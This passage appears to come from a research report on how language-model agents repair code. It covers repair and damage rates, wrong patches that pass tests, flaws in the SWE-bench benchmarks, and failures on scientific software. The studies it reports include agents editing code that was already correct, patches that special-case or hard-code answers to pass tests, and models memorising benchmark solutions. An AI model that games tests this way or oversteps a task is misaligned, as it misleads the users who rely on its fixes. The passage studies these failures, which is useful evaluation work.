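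The last column matters to anyone who checks a repair by asking the same model again. On 19 tasks, all five of GPT-5's patches failed, and the patches for the same task were far more alike than patches for different tasks. In one Astropy bug, the library silently converts a certain type of array when a user adds it to a table. The correct four-line fix removes the conversion. In all five runs, Claude left the conversion in place and added a warning about a future change, and GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore poor evidence that they are right, because they can all rest on the same misreading.

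Mehta also tested two additional instructions. Telling the models to state their understanding of the bug before editing moved Claude from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5 from 44.4% to 46.0%. GPT-5 scored 44.0% when told to write a failing test first. An experiment of this size can't distinguish these differences from noise.

### The repair rate and the damage rate

The repair loops described so far start with broken code. But a researcher who doesn't know whether a script is correct may ask a model to look for bugs, accept the change and then ask again. Nothing in that loop stops the model from changing code that was already correct.

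Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured what happens in this situation. They define two rates for a single round:

- The repair rate, α, is the probability that a wrong program is correct after the round.
- The damage rate, β, is the probability that a correct program is wrong after the round.

The experiment used 20 programming contest problems and, for each one, 40 C++ programs submitted by contestants, some correct and some not. The typical program had about 40 lines. Each problem had 23 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. In each round the model received only the current program, without tests, a record of earlier changes or a description of the problem, so it had to infer the program's purpose from the code. The loop could run for up to 100 rounds.

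The two models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both small. They either rewrote the whole program or named the single most important bug and replaced only the lines concerned. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls randomness. At 0 the model always takes its most likely next piece of text, and at 0.7 it sometimes takes others. The table shows the rates in percent.

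| Programs at the start | Temperature | Editing style | Gemini α | Gemini β | Qwen α | Qwen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | One replacement | 6.2 | 29.3 | 4.1 | 42.4 |
| Correct | 0 | Whole program | 4.0 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| Correct | 0.7 | One replacement | 2.0 | 21.6 | 0.5 | 19.0 |
| Correct | 0.7 | Whole program | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | 0 | One replacement | 2.3 | 26.1 | 0.4 | 44.0 |
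| Wrong | 0 | Whole program | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | One replacement | 0.7 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | Whole program | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The damage rate is higher than the repair rate in 15 of the 16 pairs. The exception is Gemini rewriting whole programs that started out wrong, at temperature 0. Small replacements did far more damage than complete rewrites, which conflicts with the common advice to keep changes small. Wang-Lin and colleagues suspect that a model rewriting everything can keep the logic consistent, while a model replacing two lines has to fit them to someone else's approach. The replacement prompt also asked for the most important bug, which may have encouraged the model to find one whether or not it existed.

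### What constant rates would lead to

Suppose α and β stayed the same in every round. Let p be the share of programs that are correct now. After one more round, the correct programs are the ones that were correct and survived, plus the ones that were wrong and got repaired:

new p = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

The share stops changing when the losses, pβ, equal the gains, (1 − p)α. Solving for p gives the long-run share:

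p = α / (α + β)

In the first row for Gemini, α is 0.062 and β is 0.293. All programs start correct, so p is 1. After one round 70.7% are still correct, after two rounds 51.8%, after three 39.6% and after ten 18.5%. The long-run share is 0.062 / 0.355, or 17.5%. With constant rates, this share wouldn't depend on how many programs were correct at the start, so if all of them were wrong, the share correct would also approach 17.5%.

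One round of repair fixes a share (1 − p)α of the programs and breaks a share pβ, so it increases the number of correct programs only when p is below the same fraction, α / (α + β). At Gemini's rates, blind bug-fixing improves a set of programs only if fewer than 17.5% of them are correct to begin with.

The long-run share of correct programs doesn't show how quickly a repair loop approaches it. When Gemini rewrites whole programs at temperature 0.7, each round fixes 0.3% of the incorrect programs and breaks 1.5% of the correct ones. These rates give a long-run share of 16.7%, which looks just as bad, but it would take about 38 rounds to get halfway there. After one round, 98.5% of the correct programs would still be correct. For someone who asks for a repair only once or twice, β, the rate at which correct programs are broken, is more useful than the long-run share.

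The real process departs from this calculation because the rates aren't constant. The model changes some programs in every round and others never, so an average combines two quite different groups. In the table, programs that started out wrong had rates of 2.3% and 26.1%, which give a long-run share of 8.1%. The first row, for the same model, editing style and temperature, gave 17.5%. If the rates were constant, the two shares would agree. The process also departs from the calculation at temperature 0 because the model always gives the same answer to the same program. Once it leaves a program unchanged, that program stays the same in every later round.

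### Adding and removing the same change

At temperature 0, a loop can also return to an earlier version of the program. It then repeats the same edits forever, because the model isn't given any history. Wang-Lin and colleagues found many of these cycles, far more with single replacements than with whole rewrites. The gap remained when the model wrote out its reasoning before a whole rewrite, so the reasoning step didn't cause it.

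In one two-step cycle, Gemini edited a program that computes the length of a piece of text as l − k + 1, where l and k are positions in the text. In the first round, Gemini wrote that the code used l − k and should use l − k + 1, but its edit did the reverse, changing l − k + 1 to l − k. In the second round, it wrote that the code wrongly used l − k + 1, although the code now used l − k. Its edit added the + 1 back, which restored the original program exactly. The two versions give lengths that differ by one, so they can't both be right.

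Some cycles alternate between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the user ends up with the correct one depends on which round they stop at. Asking until the model reports no more problems doesn't solve this, because in a cycle the model never stops reporting them.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for the source of this behaviour inside Qwen. They recorded the numbers the model computes internally as it reads programs, both those it confidently judged to have a bug and those it confidently judged to be fine. They averaged these numbers for each group and took the difference, which they could then add to the model's internal activity or subtract from it. When they subtracted it, the model stopped editing, which left every correct program intact but repaired none of the wrong ones. When they added a large amount of it, the model reported a fault in a program that only prints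 "Hello, World!". In this model, at least, the adjustment changed how readily the model edits without making it better at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code.

Some of the damage surely comes from models not knowing what the programs were for, but that can't explain all of it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often reject correct code even when they have the written requirements. More elaborate prompts can make them more critical.

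### Stronger models and code that is already correct

The rates in the table come from two small models working blind on short contest programs, so they aren't estimates of a current coding agent's damage rate on an analysis script. Nobody seems to have published α and β for stronger models, but there are measurements of how often an agent edits code that needs no repair, which is close.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 real bug reports from Python projects and applied the developers' own fix for each before giving the agent the original report. The right response was to leave the code unchanged, though changes to tests and comments were acceptable. The five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, edited the code in 35% to 65% of cases. Mehta ran a smaller version with 10 tasks, a more basic agent program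 and mostly older models, and found edits in 60% to 90% of runs.

The edit rate is an upper limit on the damage rate, since a program that nobody edits can't break, and the true damage rate could be well below it. However, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 3,559 pieces of code that agents had changed although the tests didn't require it, and found that undoing the change altered the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. The figure for unneeded changes by human developers was 84%. Some of the changes may also have been useful in ways that the tests didn't cover. In a research script, though, an unrequested change in behaviour may well change a result.

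The agent's instructions make a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues left the code alone. The first two columns of figures cover cases where the bug was already fixed, so no change was needed. The last two cover cases where a weaker model's attempted fix was wrong, so the code still needed repair.

| Instruction | Fixed code, Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed code, GPT-5.4 mini | Badly fixed code, Sonnet 4.6 | Badly fixed code, GPT-5.4 mini |
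|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to solve this | 56.5% | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first didn't help by itself, but they did better when also told that making no change was acceptable. Failing to notice that the bug was gone doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, because Sonnet had acknowledged that it was gone in about a quarter of the runs where it went on to edit the already fixed code. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made hardly any difference.

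The columns for badly fixed code are more worrying for somebody repairing an analysis. With only the bug report, both models left incorrect code unchanged more often than correct code. The two sets of bugs are different, and the badly fixed ones were harder, since the weaker model had failed on them. But on those same harder bugs, Sonnet solved 27.3% when it started from the original broken code and 8.7% when it started from the weaker model's failed repair. The instruction that best protected correct code lowered the second figure slightly, to 6.0%. A researcher who asks a second model to finish a first model's faulty repair is in much the same position, and would probably do better to give the second model the original script.

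## Why a fix that passes the tests can still be wrong

Ordinary software often has tests that check its output, so researchers can count the repairs that pass but are still wrong. Most published counts come from such software. A wrong repair is even easier to miss in a script without tests, so the same models probably do no better on research code.

### Two tests and the programs that pass them

Suppose a function that converts temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius subtracts 32 and divides by 2, when it should subtract 32 and multiply by 5/9. Its two tests check that 32 °F gives 0 °C and that 212 °F gives 100 °C. The function returns 0 and 90, so it fails the second test. The table shows what the faulty function and three possible repairs return.

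| Version | 32 °F (tested) | 212 °F (tested) | 98.6 °F | −40 °F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty original: (F − 32) / 2 | 0 | 90 | 33.3 | −36 |
| Return 100 if F is 212, otherwise as before | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | −36 |
| (F − 32)² / 324 | 0 | 100 | 13.7 | 16 |
| (F − 32) × 5/9 | 0 | 100 | 37 | −40 |

All three repairs pass both tests, but only the last is correct. The repair that returns 100 for an input of 212 overfits to the tests by hard-coding the expected answer, so it still converts a normal body temperature of 98.6 °F to 33.3 °C, which would be hypothermia.

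Infinitely many formulas pass both tests. Adding c(F − 32)(F − 212) to the correct formula gives a function that passes for any number c, because the added term is zero at both tested temperatures. Only c = 0 gives the correct formula. (The squared formula in the table has c = 1/324.) A third test at 98.6 °F would rule out every other value of c, but adding c(F − 32)(F − 212)(F − 98.6) instead would pass all three tests. More tests rule out more wrong programs, but no finite number of tests can rule out all of them.

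The program a repair system returns depends on the order in which it tries these programs and on when it stops. If it stops at the first one that passes, and it tries the special case for 212 before the right formula, the user gets the special case. Evaluators therefore let the model use only some of the tests, called public tests, while it works, and they judge the finished repair with private tests. A private test at 98.6 °F would catch both wrong repairs in the table. Claude's repair of Chart-17, which treated empty series separately, was a milder form of special-casing.

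### Repair tools before language models

The problem is older than language models. In 2012 the developers of GenProg, a tool that searches through variants of a faulty program for one that passes the tests, reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs. Three years later Qi, Long and colleagues re-ran archived patches from tools of this kind. According to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), they found that some patches didn't pass the tests they had supposedly passed, and others passed but broke things the program used to do. The software that ran the tests was partly at fault. When the program being repaired was the programming language PHP, the repaired version helped judge its own test results. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), who train a classifier to spot overfitted patches in *ComPass*, credit Qi's team with finding that most passing patches were wrong.

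In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues repaired small programs using one set of tests and judged the results with a second, independently developed set. Repairs made with better tests did better on the independent set. Novice programmers' fixes also overfitted, meaning they passed the first set but failed tests in the second. Trimming patches to the smallest possible change didn't eliminate overfitting.

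In 2016 Long and Rinard examined all the patches that two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, could have produced. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Allowing more kinds of change made matters worse when the tools stopped early, because they tried more wrong patches before reaching a correct one. If there were 100 wrong passing patches for each correct one, a tool that tried them in random order would find a correct one first about once in 101 attempts. Real tools try the likelier patches first and do better, but not always by much. For a 2023 review, Jun Yang and colleagues collected 1,988 passing patches from PraPR, a repair tool for Java, and 83 of them (4%) were correct.

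Language models have a big advantage over these tools because they have been trained on a lot of code. A model would almost certainly repair the temperature function with 5/9, because the formula appears many times in its training data. That training helps much less when the right calculation is specific to one laboratory's data.

### How many passing patches are wrong now

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues assembled 33 studies of how well passing tests show that a fix is correct, covering both older repair tools and coding agents. They don't give an overall error rate, because an average would mean little when the studies differ in which patches they examined, which tests they ran and who decided what was correct. The individual results are still informative.

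Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) tested a repair system on 449 tasks. For each task, a program wrote tests that were visible to the repair system, and the researchers then ran private tests on the patches that had passed the visible ones. In a second stage, the system used the results of the visible tests to refine its patches, as a repair loop does.

| Model and stage | Patches that passed the visible tests | Passed the private tests too | Failed the private tests |
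|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first attempt | 229 | 179 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after refinement | 251 | 187 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o, first attempt | 176 | 118 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o, after refinement | 198 | 127 | 71 (36%) |

With refinement, each model produced 22 more patches that passed the visible tests. For Claude, the number of correct patches rose by 8 and the number of wrong ones that passed rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 9 and 13. A user who looked only at the visible tests would have thought the gain in correct repairs was more than twice as large as it was. Both models are old, and the experiment covers only one way of refining patches.

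*BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing repair programs, RepairAgent and ReinFix, on all 835 Java bugs in Defects4J. Each program ran with two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, first without and then with a written repair plan. To make the plan, a model reads the failing tests, the surrounding code and the comments that describe the faulty code. It then writes down what the code should do, where it goes wrong and what has to change. A separate call to the same model checks the plan against that material and can send it back, for up to three rounds.

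To decide whether a plausible patch was also correct, the team compared it with the developers' fix, by hand where the two differed.

| Repair program and model | Plan | Plausible | Correct | Plausible but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent, GPT-6-Luna | no | 74 | 59 | 15 (20%) |
| RepairAgent, GPT-6-Luna | yes | 336 | 256 | 80 (24%) |
| RepairAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | 77 | 66 | 11 (14%) |
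| RepairAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 238 | 204 | 34 (14%) |
| ReinFix, GPT-6-Luna | no | 293 | 203 | 90 (31%) |
| ReinFix, GPT-6-Luna | yes | 407 | 327 | 80 (20%) |
| ReinFix, DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | 288 | 192 | 96 (33%) |
| ReinFix, DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 385 | 309 | 76 (20%) |

In the first pair of rows, the plan raised the number of correct repairs from 59 to 256, but it also raised the number of wrong repairs that passed every test from 15 to 80. Of those 80, 73 were for bugs where RepairAgent without a plan had found no passing patch. With the plan, a passing patch for such a bug is right about three times in four. This is worthwhile for someone who reviews each patch, but someone who accepts whatever passes now has a wrong patch for 9.6% of the bugs, up from 1.8%.

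However, with ReinFix, which already found many passing patches, the plan produced more correct repairs and fewer wrong ones.

Su and colleagues also removed one kind of information at a time, using RepairAgent and GPT-6-Luna. Removing the failing tests or the surrounding code led to far fewer passing patches, but the share of them that were wrong stayed at about 24%. Without the comments, that share rose to 34% (59 of 172). These are single runs, so the difference may be partly luck. Still, it makes sense that a written description of the code's purpose, which most research notebooks lack, helps a model choose among the many changes that pass the tests.

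Passing patches were also wrong more often for bugs that needed changes in several places. With the plan, 36% of the passing patches for those bugs were wrong, compared with 20% for bugs that needed a change in one place. The check on the plans was a weak safeguard, since GPT-6-Luna approved plans for 813 of the 835 bugs but only 256 of those led to a correct repair.

Deciding what counts as correct also takes judgement. In 2019, Le, Bao and colleagues asked 35 professional developers to assess 189 patches. Five developers assessed each patch, and all five agreed on 118 (62%).

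The weakest test is whether the crash has gone, which is also the test that a researcher with a broken script is most likely to use. Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, tried it on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They had 143 bugs that corrupt memory and, for each one, a small program that triggers the crash. A patch passed if 26 virtual machines could run that program over and over for ten minutes without crashing. They then compared 31 randomly chosen GPT-4o patches with the developers' own:

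- 10 did essentially the same thing as the developers' patch.
- 7 changed the right functions without properly dealing with the cause.
- 14 (45%) stopped the crash and had little else in common with the developers' patch.

A newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, stopped the crash in 43% of the bugs, twice as many as GPT-4o with the same method. The team did not check how many of those patches were correct.

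### SWE-bench and the tests that accept wrong fixes

SWE-bench, the best-known collection of repair tasks for coding agents, has 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including the scientific libraries Astropy and SymPy. A separate collection, SWE-bench Science, is devoted to scientific software. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, point out that Defects4J, unlike SWE-bench, supplies tests that expose each bug. SWE-bench is closer to real life, where a bug report rarely comes with a test. The agent sees the report and the code, and its repair counts if it passes private tests taken from the developers' own change. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of progress.

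Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) studied 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. When they ran all of the developers' tests instead of only the ones selected for the benchmark, 68 patches (8%) failed. They also generated new inputs and ran each patch and the developers' fix on them. On these inputs, 260 patches (30%) behaved differently from the developers' fix, and only 45 of those had failed the developers' tests.

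A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong, because the developers' fix may do things that nobody asked for. The team inspected 77 of the 260 patches, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified is therefore at least 8% for these three repair systems, and could be a good deal higher depending on how one counts the undecided cases.

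SWE-ABS wrote stricter tests for the same 500 tasks and re-judged 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. Of these, 2,184 (20%) failed. Errors in the program that reads the test logs can also produce wrong verdicts. UTBoost fixed such errors, and this alone changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had project maintainers review patches that had passed the tests. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and they would have rejected roughly half of these patches, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would. Maintainers also reject working code that is badly written or does too much, so not all of the rejected patches were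 incorrect.

### Tests that reject right fixes

A test can also fail a correct repair. For example, a third test of the temperature function might expect 98.6 °F to give 33.3 °C because its author got that value by running the old function. The special case for 212 would pass all three tests, and the correct formula would fail the new one. Wu and colleagues describe this risk in tools that generate extra tests from the faulty program, because those tests can treat faulty output as correct. An agent may break a correct repair to pass such a test.

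This was the main fault that OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. The best score had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

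- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. One task asks for a diagram tool to read type hints, notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests load a function called get_annotation, a name that the task never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked things that the task description left out. A SymPy task describes one problem with a function, but the developers had fixed three problems in the same change, and the tests cover all three.
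- In 5.1%, the flaws were of other kinds.

OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed.

The audit also found signs that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning included the software version in which the developers had added it. Claude Opus 4.5 could recite the lines that the developers deleted to fix an Astropy bug. This appears to be the same bug that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong in all five of Mehta's runs, so an agent may still miss a fix that another model in its family can recall.

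Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found clear evidence of such leaks for more than 65% of the tasks with every model they tested. When they renamed and rearranged the projects' code without changing what it did, the models' success rate fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. The same changes didn't lower the success rate on tasks from after the models' release, which suggests that the models had been relying on familiarity with the older code. No model has memorised a researcher's unpublished script, so scores on SWE-bench Verified probably overstate how well it will repair one.

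OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. In OpenAI's audit, human engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes through. A review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

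Wrong fixes that pass the tests raise a benchmark's score, and correct fixes that fail them lower it. These errors can cancel out, so the score may be close to the true success rate even when many individual fixes are misjudged.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's judgement

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to reduce both errors with a benchmark that grades a patch by whether a maintainer would merge it into the project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They listed the requirements a patch must meet to be accepted, called blockers, and those they would merely prefer it to meet. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

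Several of the methods are aimed at overfitting or at unfair tests:

- **Deliberate cheating:** the author of each task tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. If it works, the criteria need tightening.
- **A second right answer:** the author also writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one. If it fails, the criteria are too rigid.
- **Tests adapted to the patch:** a language model adjusts details such as function names so that the tests can run on an unexpected but valid solution. This would have helped with get_annotation.
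- **Tests by the agent:** the agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code. A test that passes before the repair tells nobody whether the repair worked.
- **Scope:** a patch may not touch files or add lines beyond set limits.

Lu and colleagues report that these methods cut errors by 81%, but they define that figure in two different ways. In one place it is the reduction in wrong solutions accepted, compared with SWE-Bench Pro. In another it is the reduction in misclassifications of every kind, compared with other leading benchmarks. The company also has a commercial interest in the result.

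A patch can fail even when its output is correct. One task asks for a single function that prints all warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is identical, but the maintainer had made this grounds for rejection because the two methods might diverge if somebody later changed the function. This wouldn't matter to a researcher repairing a one-off script.

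Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has harder tasks from more projects, including security and performance fixes. The standard solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the graders put more weight on thoroughness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest among the models compared at launch.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
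| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

These are average scores, so 45.5% isn't the share of patches that maintainers would merge. That share is probably higher, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style.

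## Ignored domain assumptions in scientific software

Scientific code relies on domain assumptions, which are facts that a field takes for granted and that programmers often don't write down. For example, code may assume that a distance is in kilometres, or that a molecule keeps the same number of electrons throughout a calculation. A repair that violates one of these assumptions can be clean code and still pass every test, because whoever wrote the tests may have taken the assumption for granted too.

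### Three bugs with an easy wrong fix

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 119 repair tasks from scientific software, and three of them show how a fix can ignore domain assumptions. The tasks are real, but the numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

One task comes from nilearn, a Python library for analysing brain scans. A brain atlas divides the brain into numbered regions. To draw an atlas on the brain's surface, the library combines several samples near each surface point into one value. Averaging works well for a measurement such as blood flow, but not for region numbers. If the samples fall in regions 10, 10 and 25, their average is 15, which may be a region on the other side of the brain. Rounding an average that isn't a whole number also gives a region number that looks valid but is wrong. The correct repair takes the most common number, here 10, and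 keeps missing samples marked as missing.

Another task concerns bedtools, a program that compares stretches of the genome. A sequencing machine produces reads, which are short strings of genetic letters. A single read can match two separate blocks of the genome, because cells cut out the stretch between them when they process a gene's RNA copy. Researchers often count a read only if a gene covers some minimum share of it. For example, if the minimum is 60% and a gene covers 40 letters in each of a read's two 50-letter blocks, it covers 80 of the 100 letters, so the read should count once. If the code divides each block's overlap by the length of the whole read, each block reaches only 40% and the code drops the read. If it divides each overlap by the length of that block, both blocks reach 80% and the code may count the read twice. The correct repair adds up the overlaps before applying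 the minimum.

The third task is in a quantum chemistry program that uses a cutoff on electron density to decide which grid points count. The grid uses the bohr, a unit of length equal to about 0.529 ångström. Suppose the cutoff is 0.01 electrons per cubic ångström and the density at some point is 0.02, so the point counts. In electrons per cubic bohr, the same density is 0.02 × 0.529³, or about 0.003. If the code converts the grid to bohr but leaves the cutoff at 0.01, the point no longer counts. The program still runs, but the cutoff is in effect almost seven times stricter.

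### How SWE-bench Science works

The 119 tasks come from 98 GitHub repositories in 20 scientific fields. Chemistry has the most tasks (24), followed by materials science (16), biology (13), biomedical engineering (12) and physics (11). Six fields have one task each. The projects average about 80,600 lines of code, and the largest has over two million.

For each task, the team copied the code from just before the fix and removed the project's history so that agents couldn't look it up. The agent receives the code, a description of the problem, the scientific definitions it needs and some public tests. After the agent submits its patch, the team runs private tests in a separate container. These tests change the size of the data, the order of the inputs or the values at the edges of the allowed range. They also check for hard-coded answers, the simplest form of overfitting to tests.

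There are three types of task:

- **Issue-driven (52 tasks):** the agent repairs a confirmed bug from the project's past.
- **Expert-exploratory (49 tasks):** a scientific workflow runs but gives a strange result, and the agent has to work out why.
- **Engineering-integration (18 tasks):** the agent connects parts of a program so that a whole calculation works from start to finish.

Xu and colleagues tested eight models in August 2026, each once per task. Claude Opus 5 and the two DeepSeek models ran in Claude Code, Kimi K3 ran in Kimi Code, and the other four ran in Codex. The last three columns of the table show the number of tasks of each type on which each model passed every private test.

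| Model | Public score | Private score | Tasks with every private test passed | Issue (of 52) | Expert (of 49) | Integration (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.64% | 75.11% | 47.90% | 20 | 32 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.00% | 73.16% | 42.02% | 14 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.32% | 75.57% | 40.34% | 18 | 23 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.32% | 66.34% | 35.29% | 13 | 22 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.12% | 63.61% | 31.93% | 9 | 23 | 6 |
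| Nex N2 | 93.28% | 61.89% | 24.37% | 6 | 18 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.32% | 61.41% | 23.53% | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.64% | 51.79% | 14.29% | 3 | 12 | 2 |

Every model did better on the expert tasks than on the confirmed bugs, which is surprising because the expert tasks are supposed to hide the cause. The difference may come from which bugs ended up in each group.

### Why the gap isn't a rate of wrong fixes

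Opus 5 averaged 96.64% on the public tests and 75.11% on the private ones. Both scores are averages of partial credit, so the gap does not show that about a fifth of its fixes were plausible but wrong. For example, an agent that passes all ten private tests on one task and eight of ten on another has a private score of 90%, but one of its two fixes is wrong.

Private scores also count tests that passed before the agent changed anything, so an agent that did nothing would still score above zero on many tasks. Opus 5 fixed 68.60% of the private tests that had been failing and kept 97.37% of the previously passing ones intact. The second figure counts a task as 100% if it had no previously passing tests.

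On the strictest measure, passing every private test, Opus 5 succeeded on 47.90% of tasks. The other 52.10% includes patches that also failed the public tests and four attempts that never finished properly, so not all of these failures were plausible fixes.

The scores allow a rough estimate of how often a patch passed the public tests but failed a private one. Each model's public score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 119, which suggests that each task was scored pass or fail on its public tests. If so, Opus 5 passed the public tests on 115 tasks. It passed every private test on 57, so at least 58 of the 115 patches (50%) looked right to the agent but failed at least one private test. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives at least 69 of 117 (59%).

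Ahmed and colleagues found 22% to 36% in the experiment on ordinary software. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues designed their private tests to expose narrow repairs and left out tasks with very simple fixes. A private test can also be wrong. But a researcher who repairs a simulation package and stops when the reproduction script works should expect many of the repairs to be incomplete.

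The August scores are also becoming outdated. *Why Coding Agents Fail at Scientific Software* (2026), a blog post on the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was at 46.22% on the public leaderboard on 24 August, which is 55 tasks instead of 48, but doesn't explain the change. Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models, but a related benchmark suggests that they would be much higher. Terminal-Bench-Science tests agents on 70 workflows from researchers' own work, which aren't repairs, and Opus 5 led its first release with 30.0%. Snorkel AI now lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3% on the same benchmark.

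### Four ways the repairs failed

Xu and colleagues sorted each failed attempt into one of four categories. The examples here are illustrations based on tasks in the benchmark.

- **Wrong or incomplete science:** the repair rests on a mistaken concept or definition, such as treating region numbers as quantities.
- **Surface repair:** the agent makes the visible symptom go away without tracing its cause. An agent might adjust the density cutoff until the one molecule in the public test gives the right answer.
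- **Incomplete repair:** the agent corrects one part of the program but not the others that depend on it. A task in the satellite library Satpy involves heights in metres and kilometres that come from several sources, and an agent could convert one source and miss the rest.
- **Failure to generalise:** the repair handles the case in front of the agent but not others that follow from the same principle. In a program that translates chemical formulas, an agent might correct the electron count for neutral rings of atoms and leave it wrong for charged ones.

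| Model | Failed attempts | Wrong or incomplete science | Surface repair | Incomplete repair | Failure to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 24 | 2 | 21 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 | 18 | 13 | 21 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 77 | 20 | 14 | 22 | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81 | 20 | 14 | 24 | 23 |
| Nex N2 | 90 | 31 | 14 | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91 | 23 | 14 | 48 | 6 |
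| Qwen3.5-397B | 102 | 26 | 15 | 33 | 28 |

The row for Opus 5 excludes its four unfinished attempts. Across all eight models, the most common failure was incomplete repair (211 of 639, or 33%), which would be a problem in any large program. Wrong science accounts for 28% and failure to generalise for 24%, so about half of the failures involve scientific knowledge or its application.

Opus 5 made only 2 surface repairs, compared with 12 to 15 for every other model. But it had 24 failures from wrong science, nearly as many as Qwen3.5, which failed far more often overall. More thorough investigation may shift a model's failures from surface repairs to wrong science. Repairs based on wrong science would be harder for a researcher to catch, because they come with a proper investigation and a coherent explanation.

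These counts depend on judgement, since a repair can be both incomplete and scientifically wrong. Xu and colleagues do not report how often independent readers agreed. The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 48 incomplete repairs and 6 failures to generalise, are so unlike the other models' that they may partly reflect how the readers sorted its attempts.

### Whether scientific guidance helps

Xu and colleagues tested whether supplying the science that models may lack helps them repair code. They compared versions of each task with and without scientific guidance, using the 91 tasks where the guidance could be removed. The guidance included principles, equations, excerpts from papers, experts' diagnoses and sometimes a repair strategy. Both versions kept the code, the public tests and the definitions needed to understand the task.

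GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each worked on both versions, at slightly lower reasoning settings than in the main test.
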